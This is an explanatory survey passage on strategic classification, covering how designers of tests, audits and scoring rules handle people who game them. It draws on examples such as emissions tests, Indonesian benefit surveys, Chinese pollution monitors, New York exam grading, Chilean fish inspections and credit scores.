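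A designer can also combine a lottery with a raised cutoff. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, analyse tests such as those for vehicle emissions, which some carmakers have cheated with "defeat devices" that reduce emissions only during testing. They prove that the best test has this form:

1. It sets a standard above the one that the designer really cares about.
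2. It gives everyone who meets the higher standard the same top chance of approval, which is 100% unless falsifying is very cheap.
3. It gives everyone else that top chance minus their cost of reaching the higher standard, or no chance if the cost is greater.

People below the standard who have some chance of passing are then indifferent between falsifying their results and leaving them alone. Small changes to the odds can make qualified people falsify their results and unqualified people not falsify theirs. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification, because it helps the designer tell the two groups apart.

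When falsifying is expensive, the rule has only a raised cutoff and no lottery, as with the exam's cutoff of 70. But if exam tricks cost just 0.02 a point, everyone's reach is 50, and the school would need a cutoff of 110 when the maximum score is 100. The table compares three ways of handling this. In the last one, everyone who scores 100 gets in, and the chance of admission for lower scores rises from 0 at 50 to 20% just below 60.

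| Rule | Wrong decisions | Spending on tricks, per member of the population |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff of 100 | 10% | 0.25 |
| Truthful lottery, chance rising from 35 to 85 | 12.5% | 0 |
| Standard of 100, with a small chance for those just below 60 | 1% | 0.16 |

Giving some unqualified people a small chance of admission cuts the error rate from 10% to 1%, because it keeps the others from raising their scores to 100. But every qualified person now has to show a score of 100, at an average cost of 0.4.

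If falsifying gets easier still, the designer also has to reject some qualified people at random. If it takes no effort or money, no test of this kind is informative, and she has to find a way to detect it. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025) analyses a test-design setting in which randomness has no value.

### Keeping to the announced odds

A lottery that stops people from gaming also gives the designer a reason to abandon it. In the coin-toss example, everyone shows their natural score, so she knows who is qualified and could avoid all mistakes by rejecting everyone who shows a 1. If people expect her to do this, they will all show a 2. Braverman and Garg prove that unless the designer can commit to her rule, no randomised rule that is more accurate than the best ordinary rule can last. Competition between colleges makes this problem worse, as it does the temptation to use all the data.

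Commitment also changes how a designer should test people over time. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) models an employer who tests a worker on probation. The need to deter manipulation limits how intensively the employer can test. An employer who can commit uses the same test throughout, even when almost certain of the worker's type.

Braverman and Garg suggest adding noise to the features, because it is easier to withhold information from a designer than to stop her using it. Suppose an exam board adds a random number between −5 and 5 to every score before the school sees it, and the school accepts anyone with a resulting score of at least 60. An applicant with a natural score of 55 never gets in, one with 65 always does, and each point in between raises the chance of admission by 0.1. These are the same odds as under the truthful rule, so nobody gains by buying points. The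 school has no reason to move its cutoff, because most people above 60 are qualified and most people below it aren't. It gets the truthful rule's 2.5% error rate without having to keep a promise, provided it can't get hold of the original scores.

### Treating like cases differently

Under a lottery, two applicants with the same score can get different decisions, which Braverman and Garg note may be unacceptable or even illegal in some settings. This may seem especially unfair under a truthful rule, because the designer knows who is qualified. An exam applicant who scores 63 has an 80% chance of getting in, so the school knowingly rejects one in five qualified applicants with that score.

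One reply is that a lottery gives similar people the same chance, while an ordinary cutoff may not once people game it. When half of the applicants have access to a cheaper crammer, a cutoff of 75 admits someone with a natural score of 62 who uses the cheaper crammer and rejects an equally able person who uses the expensive one. The lottery whose admission odds rise between scores of 50 and 70 gives both a 60% chance. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) also notes that rules under which nobody gains by falsifying place no burden on people and level the playing field.

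Another reply is that luck already affects most tests, since people have good and bad days. Adding noise to the scores might also satisfy a law that requires the same decision for the same recorded score. But this only moves the randomness to an earlier stage, and a qualified person rejected because of it is no better off.

The case for a lottery is therefore strongest when some people can game a rule much more easily than others. If everyone can game it equally well, the cutoff of 70 already treats equally able people equally and makes no mistakes, so the lottery's only advantage is that nobody has to resort to tricks.

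## Checking features: verification and audits

Secrecy and lotteries make a feature less worthwhile to game. A designer can also check whether people report the feature truthfully, but this doesn't stop them from changing the feature without changing what it is meant to measure. If a school asks how many books a family owns, an inspector can expose a family that claims 500 and has 50. But the inspector can't object if the family bought 450 more to reach 500 and never opened them, because its answer is true.

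To catch the second family, the school would have to check something else, such as whether the child can talk about the books. Families could game that new feature too, by coaching the child. Governments have had the same trouble with taxes. *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2020) describes how England and Scotland once taxed houses by their windows, an easily visible sign of wealth, and people boarded their windows up. Counting the windows more carefully would not have stopped people from doing this.

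### Do people lie about a feature or change it?

Banerjee and colleagues ran an experiment in Indonesia that separated false reports from real changes. Most Indonesian households have no official record of income, so the government uses their housing and possessions to decide who gets anti-poverty benefits. In 2015 it sent enumerators to 25 million households. The researchers added two questions in each of the 34 provinces, choosing at random between flat-screen televisions and the number of rooms for the first, and between mobile phone SIM cards and toilets for the second.

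About six months later, a separate national survey covered all four items. In provinces where the enumerators had asked about televisions, households were 1.7 percentage points less likely to report owning one, a drop of 15%. A year later, the difference had disappeared. Retailers' data showed no fall in television sales, which would have had to drop by 61% to explain the change in reports. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that at least 96% of the drop came from changes in reporting rather than ownership.

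The other three questions had no detectable effect, possibly because an enumerator walking through a house can see its rooms and toilet, while a family can hide a television under a tarp.

This is good evidence that people lie more readily than they give up things they want, at least when they don't know the exact rule. Indonesia's formula was secret and combined dozens of facts about each household. A simple public rule might lead to more real changes, as the window tax did.

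### How often to check

Suppose that a false report gains a person $G$. The designer checks a share $p$ of reports, every check of a false report exposes it, and anyone she catches loses the benefit and pays a fine $F$. A liar then keeps $G$ with probability $1-p$ and pays $F$ with probability $p$. Lying doesn't pay if

$$(1-p)\,G-pF\le 0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p\ge\frac{G}{G+F}$$

If the designer audits a fraction $p$ of reports, and a liar who is caught loses the benefit $G$ and pays a fine $F$, lying has an expected cost of $p(G+F)$. With a benefit of 100 and a fine of 400, she has to check 20% of reports to remove the gain from lying. She sets this cost, so she doesn't have to estimate it as she would the effort that exam tricks take, but people still have to believe that she will carry out the checks.

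With heavy fines, the designer can check fewer reports, but the law may cap fines, and poor people may be unable to pay them. Checks can also miss lies. If a check exposes a lie with probability $q$, the designer needs to check a share $p\ge G/\big(q(G+F)\big)$ of reports. The table shows the minimum share when the benefit is 100.

| Fine | Checks expose every lie | Checks expose half of lies |
|---|---|---|
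| 9,900 | 1% | 2% |
| 400 | 20% | 40% |
| 100 | 50% | 100% |
| 25 | 80% | no share is enough |
| 0 | 100% | no share is enough |

Checks can also wrongly flag honest people as liars. Suppose they catch every lie but also flag 5% of the honest people they cover. If the designer does just enough checking to deter lies, honest recipients lose an average of 5 each, whatever the fine. With a fine of 400, 1% of them lose 500 each. With a fine of 9,900, 0.05% of them lose 10,000 each. Raising fines to save on audits therefore concentrates the harm from mistakes on fewer people.

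### Whom to check

*Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2020) works out how an agency should use a limited number of audits. The agency knows some features from its own records and relies on people to report the rest. A housing agency, for example, may have an applicant's welfare records but have to ask about drug use. People face no penalty for lying unless an audit exposes the lie. Without audits, an agency that uses an ordinary scoring rule can make honesty everyone's best choice only by ignoring the self-reported features.

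If the agency serves everyone whose score passes a threshold, the best policy is simple:

- It doesn't audit reports that must be true, given its records.
- It always audits reports that must be false.
- It spreads the remaining audits evenly over suspicious reports, which pass the threshold but come from people who might have failed it by telling the truth.

Spreading audits evenly across suspicious claims is best because every successful lie brings the same benefit. If the agency audited some suspicious claims less often than others, liars would make those claims.

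Suppose the agency has 100 applicants and can audit ten of them, and about half of the applicants honestly make suspicious claims. Someone who lies then has about a 20% chance of being audited, so a fine of four times the benefit is just about enough to deter them. If 80 applicants honestly make such claims, the chance falls to about 12%, and a liar can expect to gain about 38 if the benefit is worth 100.

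Estornell and colleagues consider one person who is thinking of lying while everyone else is honest, which leaves out the risk that many people lie at once. If the other half of the applicants all lied, the agency would have 100 suspicious claims and could audit only 10% of them, so each lie would gain 50 on average. The same policy can therefore sustain either honesty or mass lying. The agency would need 20 audits instead of 10 to rule out mass lying.

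#### A fixed number of places

The problem is harder when the agency has a fixed number of places and gives them to the people with the highest scores. Whether a lie wins someone a place then depends on what others report, so some lies are worth more than others. The best policy may leave the least valuable lies unaudited. Working out which lies to leave unaudited is NP-hard, even with only four applicants.

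A simple alternative is to audit every winner with the same probability. If there are $B$ audits and $k$ places, and the fine is $c$ times the benefit, Estornell and colleagues prove that the most anyone can gain by lying is higher than under the best policy by at most

$$\max\Big(0,\;1-\frac{(1+c)B}{k}\Big)$$

as a share of the benefit. With 50 places, ten audits and a fine of four times the benefit, this is zero and nobody gains by lying. With five audits, it is half the benefit. Mass lying is less of a threat here, because the number of winners stays the same however many people lie.

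#### Knowing whether audits are enough

An agency may know the best audit policy without knowing whether it makes everyone honest. Estornell and colleagues prove that, even with only two applicants, calculating the smallest incentive to lie that any policy could achieve is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a puzzle when even finding one may be difficult. An applicant's chance of being audited depends on how many others are likely to make suspicious claims, and working that out can require counting a huge number of feature combinations.

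This is less of an obstacle in practice than it sounds. When the agency uses a threshold, the calculation is quick for some common scores, including logistic ones, if the features follow a distribution that makes the math easy. In other cases, the agency can estimate the answer by simulating many groups of applicants, as long as it can tell which claims are suspicious.

### Testing people in stages

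Repeated tests can discourage some of the empty changes that audits can't expose. Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers*, model a ladder of levels, with harder tests and larger rewards at higher levels. Each test can promote people, demote them, or, when the evidence is unclear, leave them where they are without a decision. People can game the test or improve themselves. Gaming takes less effort but raises only their score on that test.

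Improvement has an advantage over gaming because most of it lasts. In one set of simulations, a unit of gaming takes 0.75 units of effort, a unit of improvement takes 0.80, and people keep 90% of their ability from one round to the next. Keeping a score one unit higher for ten rounds takes 7.5 units of effort by gaming, which has to be repeated every round. Improvement takes 0.8 in the first round and 0.08 in each later round to replace what fades, or about 1.5 in total.

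Given how much effort gaming and improvement each take here, everyone would game a single test. With a series of tests, the designer can make each one only slightly harder than the last, so that people who have improved enough to pass one are always close enough to the next to find more effort worthwhile. People who only game start from scratch on every test and get stuck around the highest level they can reach by gaming. Huang and colleagues prove that if the steps between tests are small enough, always improving leaves people better off in the long run than always gaming. The guarantee fails if gaming takes far less effort than improvement or the rewards are very large.

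The theorem compares two fixed habits and assumes that people choose how much effort to make by looking only at the next reward. People that short-sighted would always game if they were free to choose. Huang and colleagues therefore simulated a far-sighted person who could mix the two, and found that improvement could still make up most of the best plan. But occasional improvement can also make the classifier less accurate. In another simulation, it let people who mostly gamed reach more levels at which they could cheat.

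The classifier can withhold a decision to prevent errors when the evidence is weak. Changing how readily it did so generally had only mild effects on the simulated people. The ladder also depends on gaming wearing off between tests, so it would not help with unread books, which a family can show again every year for free.

### Taking measurement away from interested people

Sometimes the person who reports a feature is an official with a stake in the result. In China, local officials' promotions depend partly on meeting targets, which in recent years have included air quality. Their environmental bureaus used to collect the pollution readings and send them to the central government, which did not validate them. A bureau could leave out very polluted hours or report a lower number. Between 2012 and 2014, the central government connected the monitors to a system that sent it readings in real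 time and flagged stations whose readings didn't fit those of nearby stations.

Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, found that automation immediately raised reported levels of PM10, a measure of fine particles in the air, by 35%, and the increase lasted. They compared readings from just before and just after the switch at 654 stations in 123 cities. Satellite measurements of haze did not jump, so the air had not suddenly become dirtier, and the equipment that measured PM10 stayed the same.

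Underreporting varied widely between cities. Greenstone and colleagues found a statistically significant increase in reported PM10 in 33 of the 74 cities they could study individually. Poorer and more polluted cities tended to hide more. Reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6%, and sulphur dioxide showed no significant change, presumably because PM10 nearly always determined the index the government used to judge officials.

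After automation, PM10 readings showed no sign of clustering around the official thresholds. Online searches for anti-haze masks tripled and searches for air filters rose by 17–20%, which suggests that people had been protecting themselves too little. Publicity about pollution at the time may explain some of the increase.

Automation protects a reading between the monitor and the government, but people can still change the air around the monitor. Greenstone and colleagues mention press reports of people spraying water in front of monitors, although they think this may be less common than misreporting was. The monitor then correctly measures unusually clean air, so a check of the data would find nothing false. People may also find new ways to influence the people who do the monitoring. Slides from a 2026 discussion at ABFER, a network of economists in Asia, outline a newer study of Chinese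 pollution control. In that study, collusive ties formed through procurement after a reform, and underreporting followed.

#### When a second check makes things worse

A safeguard in New York's high school exit exams, the Regents, seems to have made manipulation easier. Teachers graded exams from their own school, and in maths and science they had to re-score every exam that scored between 60 and 64, just below the usual pass mark of 65. The rule was meant to make marginal scores more accurate, but it also gave teachers a second chance to find the missing points. Scores were manipulated in other subjects too. Andrews (2016) reported that students were 14 times as likely to get a 65 as a 64 in history.

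In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019) compared the actual distribution of exam scores with the smooth curve they would expect without manipulation. Using 1.6 million exams from 2004 to 2010, they estimated that teachers had inflated more than 40% of the scores that would have fallen just below a cutoff, or about 6% of all exams. Manipulation fell by about 80% in 2011, when the state told schools to stop re-scoring marginal exams. It disappeared in 2012, when teachers from other schools took over the grading at central sites.

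Performance pay and pressure on schools to raise pass rates did not explain the pattern. Dee and colleagues conclude that an important motive was to help students avoid the consequences of failing. Fining students would have been useless, since they had not changed anything. The state succeeded by assigning the grading to people who didn't know the students.

Accurate grading hurt some of these students and helped others. An inflated score raised a student's chance of graduating by 16.7 percentage points, but lowered the chance of taking the courses and exams for a more advanced diploma by 9.8 points. Dee and colleagues suggest that students who passed only because of an inflated score missed an opportunity to learn the introductory material properly.

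### How fish vendors adapted to inspections

Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduce. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) reports a 2015 experiment on how well inspections enforced the ban. The experiment covered 106 circuits, which are groups of vendors who move together between street markets on set days of the week. The researchers randomly assigned 83 of the circuits to receive government inspectors, who confiscated the fish from vendors they caught and fined them $200, about two weeks' earnings. The researchers also sent mystery shoppers on about 900 visits to ask for hake, even when none was on display.

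In circuits with only inspections, the share of vendors with fresh hake on display fell by 17.8 percentage points compared with circuits with neither inspections nor a publicity campaign. When the researchers also counted hidden and frozen hake, the estimated fall was 13.0 points and no longer statistically significant. Some vendors hid their hake in a cooler behind the price board. Others put it on ice and claimed to have frozen it in August, before the ban. Selling frozen hake was illegal too, but inspectors tended to let it pass.

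These tricks lower the chance that a check exposes a violation. If an inspector finds hidden fish only half the time, the audit condition requires twice as many visits. But in Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model, more frequent visits can increase illegal sales for a while. Although the visits deter a vendor by making her expect more inspections, she also learns from them what inspectors overlook.

The researchers also varied the inspection schedule at random. The table shows the change in the share of vendors who would sell hake in any form. About half of the inspected circuits also had the publicity campaign.

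| Inspections | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| On a predictable schedule | −6.0 |
| On an unpredictable schedule | −19.2 |
| Several times a week | −7.0 |
| Once a week | −16.2 |

The advantage of unpredictable visits is statistically significant (p = 0.036). Vendors who know when inspectors will come can sell their hake on other days, at the next market on their circuit. The evidence that frequent visits backfire is much weaker, because a difference of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.28). The experiment also lasted only a month, and in the model frequent inspections become the more effective policy once vendors have learned all they can.

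The publicity campaign used letters, flyers and posters to ask consumers to respect the ban. On its own, it reduced displayed hake by 13.3 points and hake in any form by 13.1 points, though the second estimate is less certain. In the audit condition, a campaign like this lowers $G$, the gain from breaking the rule, rather than raising the chance of getting caught. Sellers can still hide hake from inspectors, but that doesn't restore the lost demand. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak found the campaign almost as cost-effective as inspections, and the Chilean government later expanded it.

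## What robust rules do to the people they classify

Audits put most of the cost of robustness on people who lie. A raised cutoff puts it on qualified people instead, like the exam takers who buy points to reach 70. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this cost the social burden. It is the average amount that qualified people would have to spend to get accepted:

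$$B(f)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{y\,:\,f(y)=\text{accept}} c(x,y)\ \Big|\ x\text{ is qualified}\Big]$$

The definition counts the cost each qualified person would have to incur to be accepted, whether or not they choose to incur it, so it doesn't assume that people respond perfectly. On the exam, where qualified people's natural scores are spread evenly from 60 to 100 and each added point costs 0.1, the burden of a cutoff $c$ is $(c-60)^2/800$.

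| Published cutoff | Wrong decisions | Social burden |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10% | 0 |
| 65 | 5% | 0.031 |
| 70 | none | 0.125 |
| 75 | 5% | 0.281 |

Raising the cutoff from 60 to 65 removes half the errors and puts a quarter as much burden on qualified applicants as a cutoff of 70 would. Raising it from 65 to 70 removes the other half but adds three times as much burden as the first increase. A school that gives any weight to the burden on its applicants might therefore stop short of 70.

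Milli and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, any rule that is more accurate under gaming than the best naive rule also has a higher social burden. They rank people's features by how likely someone with those features is to be qualified. Moving further up the ranking takes more effort, and moving down takes none. Every rule therefore works like a cutoff on the ranking, as with separable costs. A cutoff below the naive one only lets in more people who are probably unqualified, so the designer can gain accuracy only by raising the cutoff, which makes acceptance harder for qualified people.

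Retraining's fixed points look better when judged by the burden they place on qualified people. Milli and colleagues show that these fixed points form a range of cutoffs that ends at the most accurate one, and that the others in the range impose a lower burden. On the exam, retraining stops at 65, the fixed point that is least accurate but also places the least burden on qualified people.

The theorem depends on its assumption about costs, which implies that a student could get a better SAT score by accepting a worse record of extracurricular activities, without spending anything. The theorem also doesn't cover rules that use chance. The truthful exam lottery and a cutoff of 67.5 both get 2.5% of decisions wrong. The cutoff admits every qualified person, but they spend an average of 0.07 each. Under the lottery, they spend nothing, but their average chance of admission is 3 percentage points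 lower, a loss worth 0.03. At that level of accuracy, qualified people as a group should prefer the lottery.

### Unequal burdens and credit scores

The same cutoff can burden one group more than another because qualified members of the first group have lower scores. Milli and colleagues give the example of an employer who counts grammatical errors in job applications. Careless applicants make more of them, but so do careful applicants who aren't native speakers.

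Suppose that qualified people's natural exam scores are spread evenly from 60 to 100 in one group and from 60 to 80 in another. A cutoff of 65 imposes a burden of 0.031 on the first group and 0.063 on the second, and a cutoff of 70 raises these to 0.125 and 0.25. Raising the cutoff to make the rule more robust quadruples the gap between the groups. The gap also grows with the cutoff if both groups have the same scores but one finds each point harder to gain.

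Milli and colleagues looked for this pattern in 301,536 American credit scores, rescaled from 0 to 100. Lenders typically required a score of 58 for their best rates. The data recorded whether each borrower fell at least 90 days behind on a debt over the next 18 to 24 months. Among borrowers who repaid, black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. If lenders raised the cutoff from 58 to 63 to allow for gaming, every creditworthy person below 58 would need five more points, and this would affect a larger share of black borrowers than of white borrowers.

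The burden gap grew as the cutoff rose at every cost per point the researchers tried, and it grew faster when they assumed that black borrowers paid more per point. The difference in scores is real, but the costs are assumptions, so the study is good evidence of the effect's direction but weak evidence of its size.

### A subsidy that hurts the people it is for

When half of the exam takers had a cheaper crammer, some errors were unavoidable. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, ask who suffers from such errors when members of an advantaged social group can game the rule more easily. They assume that the designer must use one rule for everyone, since the law often forbids separate rules for different groups.

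The cutoff that would classify the advantaged group perfectly is higher than the one that would classify the disadvantaged group perfectly. Any cutoff outside the range between them makes needless errors. A cutoff inside that range is too low for the advantaged group and too high for the disadvantaged group, so the designer wrongly accepts only advantaged people and wrongly rejects only disadvantaged people, however she weighs the two kinds of error. Hu and colleagues prove a similar result for several features when manipulation costs are linear.

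One possible remedy is to subsidize the disadvantaged group's costs. Suppose that raising an exam score costs advantaged people 0.05 a point and disadvantaged people 0.1. Every cutoff from 70 to 80 has the same error rate, and the school chooses 70 because it slightly prefers admitting an unqualified person to rejecting a qualified one. It then offers to pay half of the disadvantaged group's costs. Everyone now has a reach of 20 points, so the school can raise the cutoff to 80 and make no mistakes.

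| Natural score of a disadvantaged applicant | Pays at 70, no subsidy | Pays at 80, with subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| 62 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 68 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 85 | 0 | 0 |

The subsidy benefits nobody in the disadvantaged group, because all of its qualified members were already getting in without it. Their average spending doubles. The advantaged group also loses, since its unqualified members no longer get in and many of its qualified members pay more. Only the school gains, and only if it values the extra accuracy more than the money it spends.

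In Hu and colleagues' example, some disadvantaged people also lose their places. Scores run from 0 to 1, and disadvantaged people are qualified from 0.3 upwards. The designer's best plan is to pay about 44% of their costs of raising their scores and to raise the cutoff from 0.398 to 0.546. Disadvantaged people with natural scores between 0.3 and 0.348 got in before but are now rejected. Someone at 0.35 still gets in, but pays 0.99 instead of 0.47, even with the subsidy.

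Subsidies don't always backfire. If the school had started with a cutoff of 80, the same subsidy would have let in qualified people whom it used to reject and halved others' costs. Hu and colleagues advise designers who offer a subsidy not to change how they classify people. But if the school kept its cutoff at 70, the subsidy would also help unqualified people reach it, and the error rate would rise from 5% to 10%.

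### Features that cause the label

These results assume that every change applicants make to their features is gaming. If changing their features makes applicants better qualified, their spending isn't only a burden, and the designer may not want to prevent it.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, give the example of a software company that favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. Writing code for these projects may make people better engineers, or people who are already good engineers may simply enjoy it. The company's past data could look the same either way. But once the company announces that contributions count, applicants who contribute more will only look more skilled, unless contributing also makes them better engineers.

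A feature that causes the label can still be a poor one to reward. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who wants patients to reduce their risk of heart disease. High cholesterol raises that risk, and patients can lower their cholesterol with drugs or a better diet. Both are real improvements, but the doctor may prefer the diet because the drugs can have side effects. A rule that rewards low cholesterol leaves the choice between drugs and diet to the patient.

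A feature can be worth rewarding even if it doesn't cause the label. For example, people may study to raise their exam scores, and studying makes them more able even though the score itself doesn't. Miller and colleagues construct a case where a classifier uses only a consequence of the label, yet people improve because changing the cause along with the consequence is easier than faking the consequence alone. To predict a rule's effect, a designer has to know both which features are causes and what people would do to satisfy the rule.

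#### Does rewarding improvement require causal inference?

Miller and colleagues prove that a general method for designing rules that reward improvement could also be used to discover causes. Suppose two variables, such as contributions and skill, are directly linked, but nobody knows which causes the other. The method would settle the question as follows:

1. Treat skill as the label, and set the costs so that people can change only their contributions.
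2. Ask the method for a rule that would raise average skill.
3. If it finds one, contributions cause skill. If it correctly reports that no such rule exists, skill causes contributions.

Repeating this for every linked pair would reveal the direction of every link. Observational data can't generally reveal those directions, so no method using only such data can always produce rules that reward improvement.

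The proof assumes that people can always raise a variable's average by changing one of its causes. Miller and colleagues show that this holds in a broad class of models, but they give an exception. If a training course helped half of its students and harmed the other half by the same amount, it would affect skill, but sending more people on it would leave average skill unchanged.

A more important limit is that the proof assumes a method that works for every population, however hard or easy each change is for people to make, including artificial cases where they can change only one thing. A school with one exam has a much easier problem. It needs to know whether applicants would study or buy tricks, and whether studying helps, but it doesn't need to work out every causal relationship. It could also find a good rule by luck or by trial and error. Miller and colleagues say their theorems are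 "not hardness results per se", since experiments can reveal causes. In practice, historical data on who succeeded are not enough.

The definition of improvement is also lenient. A rule counts as rewarding improvement if it raises the average label at all, even if only one person in a hundred improves and the rest game the rule.

### Studying and cheating

In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) work out which kinds of effort a designer can encourage when she sees only the results. In their main example, a teacher grades students on a test and homework. Students can study, cheat on the test, or copy homework answers from the internet. An hour of studying adds 2 points to each score, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework.

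Cheating is the quickest way to raise either score, but the teacher can still get students to study. If each score counts for half of the grade, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the grade, while an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5. More generally, if the test has weight $w$ and the homework has weight $1-w$, studying is best when

$$3w\le 2\quad\text{and}\quad 3(1-w)\le 2$$

The teacher can therefore give the test any weight from one third to two thirds. (These limits assume that every hour has the same effect. With diminishing returns the right weights change, but some weights still work.)

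A student would need 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying to match the result of an hour of studying. If an hour of cheating or copying added 5 points instead of 3, the student would need only 24 minutes of each. The student could then replace an hour of studying with 48 minutes of cheating and copying and use the other 12 minutes to raise the scores further, so no grading rule that rewards higher scores could make that student study.

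Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that some set of weights will encourage the desired effort unless students can replace it with less of some other effort and do just as well on every feature. The designer never needs a rule more complicated than a weighted total, and an algorithm can find the weights quickly.

Checks on cheating can remove the obstacle. Suppose invigilators halved the gain from cheating, from 5 points an hour to 2.5. Students would then need 48 minutes of cheating and 24 minutes of copying to match an hour of studying. The teacher could make studying worthwhile by giving the test between 60% and 80% of the grade, without addressing the copied homework.

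These results assume that each activity is equally productive for every student and that the teacher knows how productive it is. If some students gain 5 points an hour from cheating and copying, no weights will make them study, even weights that work for their classmates. Kleinberg and Raghavan also assume that students always want a higher score, whereas an applicant facing a cutoff stops trying to raise their score once they reach it. Efthymiou and colleagues extend the analysis to cutoffs and find that searching for a good rule is generally difficult but becomes tractable when the designer wants to encourage only one feature.

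Students must also understand the weights. In user studies, Ebrahimi and colleagues found that people misjudge how much each feature counts. A student who thinks the test is worth 80% of the grade would cheat on it, even if the true weights were equal. Efthymiou and colleagues show in theory that people who are unsure of a rule favour features they expect to matter and feel certain about, which may not be the ones the designer wants them to work on. The user studies tested how people respond to a classifier, not whether a rule made anyone better qualified, and direct experimental evidence on that question is scarce.

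### What a designer loses by dropping changeable features

The grading example shows the problem with dropping every feature that people can game. If the teacher stopped counting homework because students copy it, the test alone would reward cheating over studying. If she then dropped the test too and graded students on something they couldn't change, such as last year's marks, nobody would cheat, but the grade would give them no reason to study. Kleinberg and Raghavan make the same objection to any rule whose outcome behaviour cannot affect.

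A raised cutoff can also reduce the number of people who become qualified. Suppose that exam takers can raise their scores by learning the material at a cost of 0.08 a point, while tricks still cost 0.1. Everyone who wants a higher score now studies, and gaining up to 12.5 points is worth the cost. With a cutoff of 60, everyone with a natural score between 47.5 and 60 studies until they are qualified. They make up 12.5% of the population, and the school makes no mistakes. A cutoff of 70 also produces no mistakes and just as much studying, but most of the people who study were already qualified, and only 2.5% of the population become qualified.

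If learning cost 0.2 a point, everyone would buy tricks instead. The raised cutoff would be right again, and dropping the exam would not discourage any learning. The best rule therefore depends on whether tricks or learning costs less per point, which can change when a new cram school opens or a school gets a better teacher.

A designer may face both manipulation and improvement at once. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) describes a firm that wants unqualified people to improve, but also wants to let qualified people manipulate their features if these would otherwise be too low to be accepted. Naggita (2026), in *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives*, studies how to set reachable targets that maximize improvement.

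Some features are worth dropping because they encourage harmful behavior. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, who argues that a tool for predicting child neglect could discourage poor families from using food stamps or public housing if it counts such help as a sign of risk.

### Rules that use only causes

A designer who knows which features cause the label could use only those. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) shows when this is the most accurate choice. Suppose borrowers with family support can repay a loan if they earn at least 40,000, while others need at least 50,000. The bank sees a borrower's income and education but not family support. Education helps predict family support but doesn't help anyone repay.

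The bank can ignore education and require an income of 50,000. If borrowers can raise their incomes by at least 10,000, everyone who earns between 40,000 and 50,000 will reach the cutoff, and everyone the bank accepts will be able to repay. Everyone it rejects earns less than 40,000 and could not have repaid. The rule makes no mistakes, and it would still make none if people could raise their incomes by 15,000 or 20,000, because anyone who reaches the cutoff becomes able to repay. On the original exam, the school had to know people's reach exactly, because extra reach let unqualified people in.

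If borrowers could raise their incomes by only 5,000, the bank would reject people with family support who earned between 40,000 and 45,000, although they would have repaid. The guarantee also requires that a high enough income can make up for any hidden disadvantage. If it can't, a rule based only on causes leaves out useful information from other features. Its loss still stays bounded when people respond to the rule, whereas Góis and colleagues show that the loss of a rule trained on all the features has no such bound.

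They also question whether robust rules are bad for the people they classify. In the short run, their model agrees with Milli and colleagues that people lose, because fewer of them get accepted. But a borrower who games the rule, gets a mortgage and then loses the house may regret it. Suppose that a loan is worth 1 and that a bank adopts a robust rule. As a result, 10% of applicants improve instead of gaming, another 5% who would have defaulted no longer get a loan, and applicants' costs rise by an average of 0.03. Applicants gain on average if a default costs them more than

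$$\frac{0.03+0.05}{0.10+0.05}\approx 0.53$$

The harm from a default can be smaller than the benefit of the loan, and people can still benefit from the stricter rule. The evidence comes from theory and simulations, although New York's inflated exam scores did similar harm to the students who missed out on more advanced courses.

Tests on realistic data also favour accounting for improvement. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) compares three linear classifiers on one synthetic dataset and four real ones, on subjects such as income, credit and law school. The classifier that accounted for improvement had the lowest error rate after people responded, regardless of the amount of training data. The responses and new labels were simulated, so the test shows the value of knowing how people improve but doesn't measure how often they improve.

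### When strict robustness is the right aim

In many applications there is no improvement to encourage. A message that a spammer rewrites to get past a filter is still spam. The phone users in Kenya didn't earn more by making extra calls, so a lender that ignored calls would not have discouraged anything useful. When a government gives benefits to poor households, a household that is not poor could truly qualify only by becoming poorer, which the government doesn't want to reward.

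Improvement can also be possible but irrelevant to the decision. After a natural disaster, an aid agency has to find the people who need help now. Milli and colleagues use this example to argue for a compromise between preventing gaming and keeping aid accessible, since people who game the rule use up supplies meant for victims, but victims may find it very hard to prove their need.

When places are limited, unqualified people who pass can take places from qualified people, and the social burden leaves out this harm. Suppose again that people can raise their exam scores only with tricks, and that the school has room for 40% of the population, exactly the share that is qualified. With a cutoff of 60, too many people pass, so the school draws lots among them. Passing no longer guarantees a place, so people buy at most 8.3 points, and everyone who passes has an 83% chance of getting in. Qualified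 people spend nothing on tricks, but they lose 0.17 each on average because unqualified people take some of the places. With a cutoff of 70, all qualified people get in, and they spend an average of 0.125 on tricks. The stricter rule is better for qualified people as a group, although those with natural scores below about 68 would still prefer the lottery.
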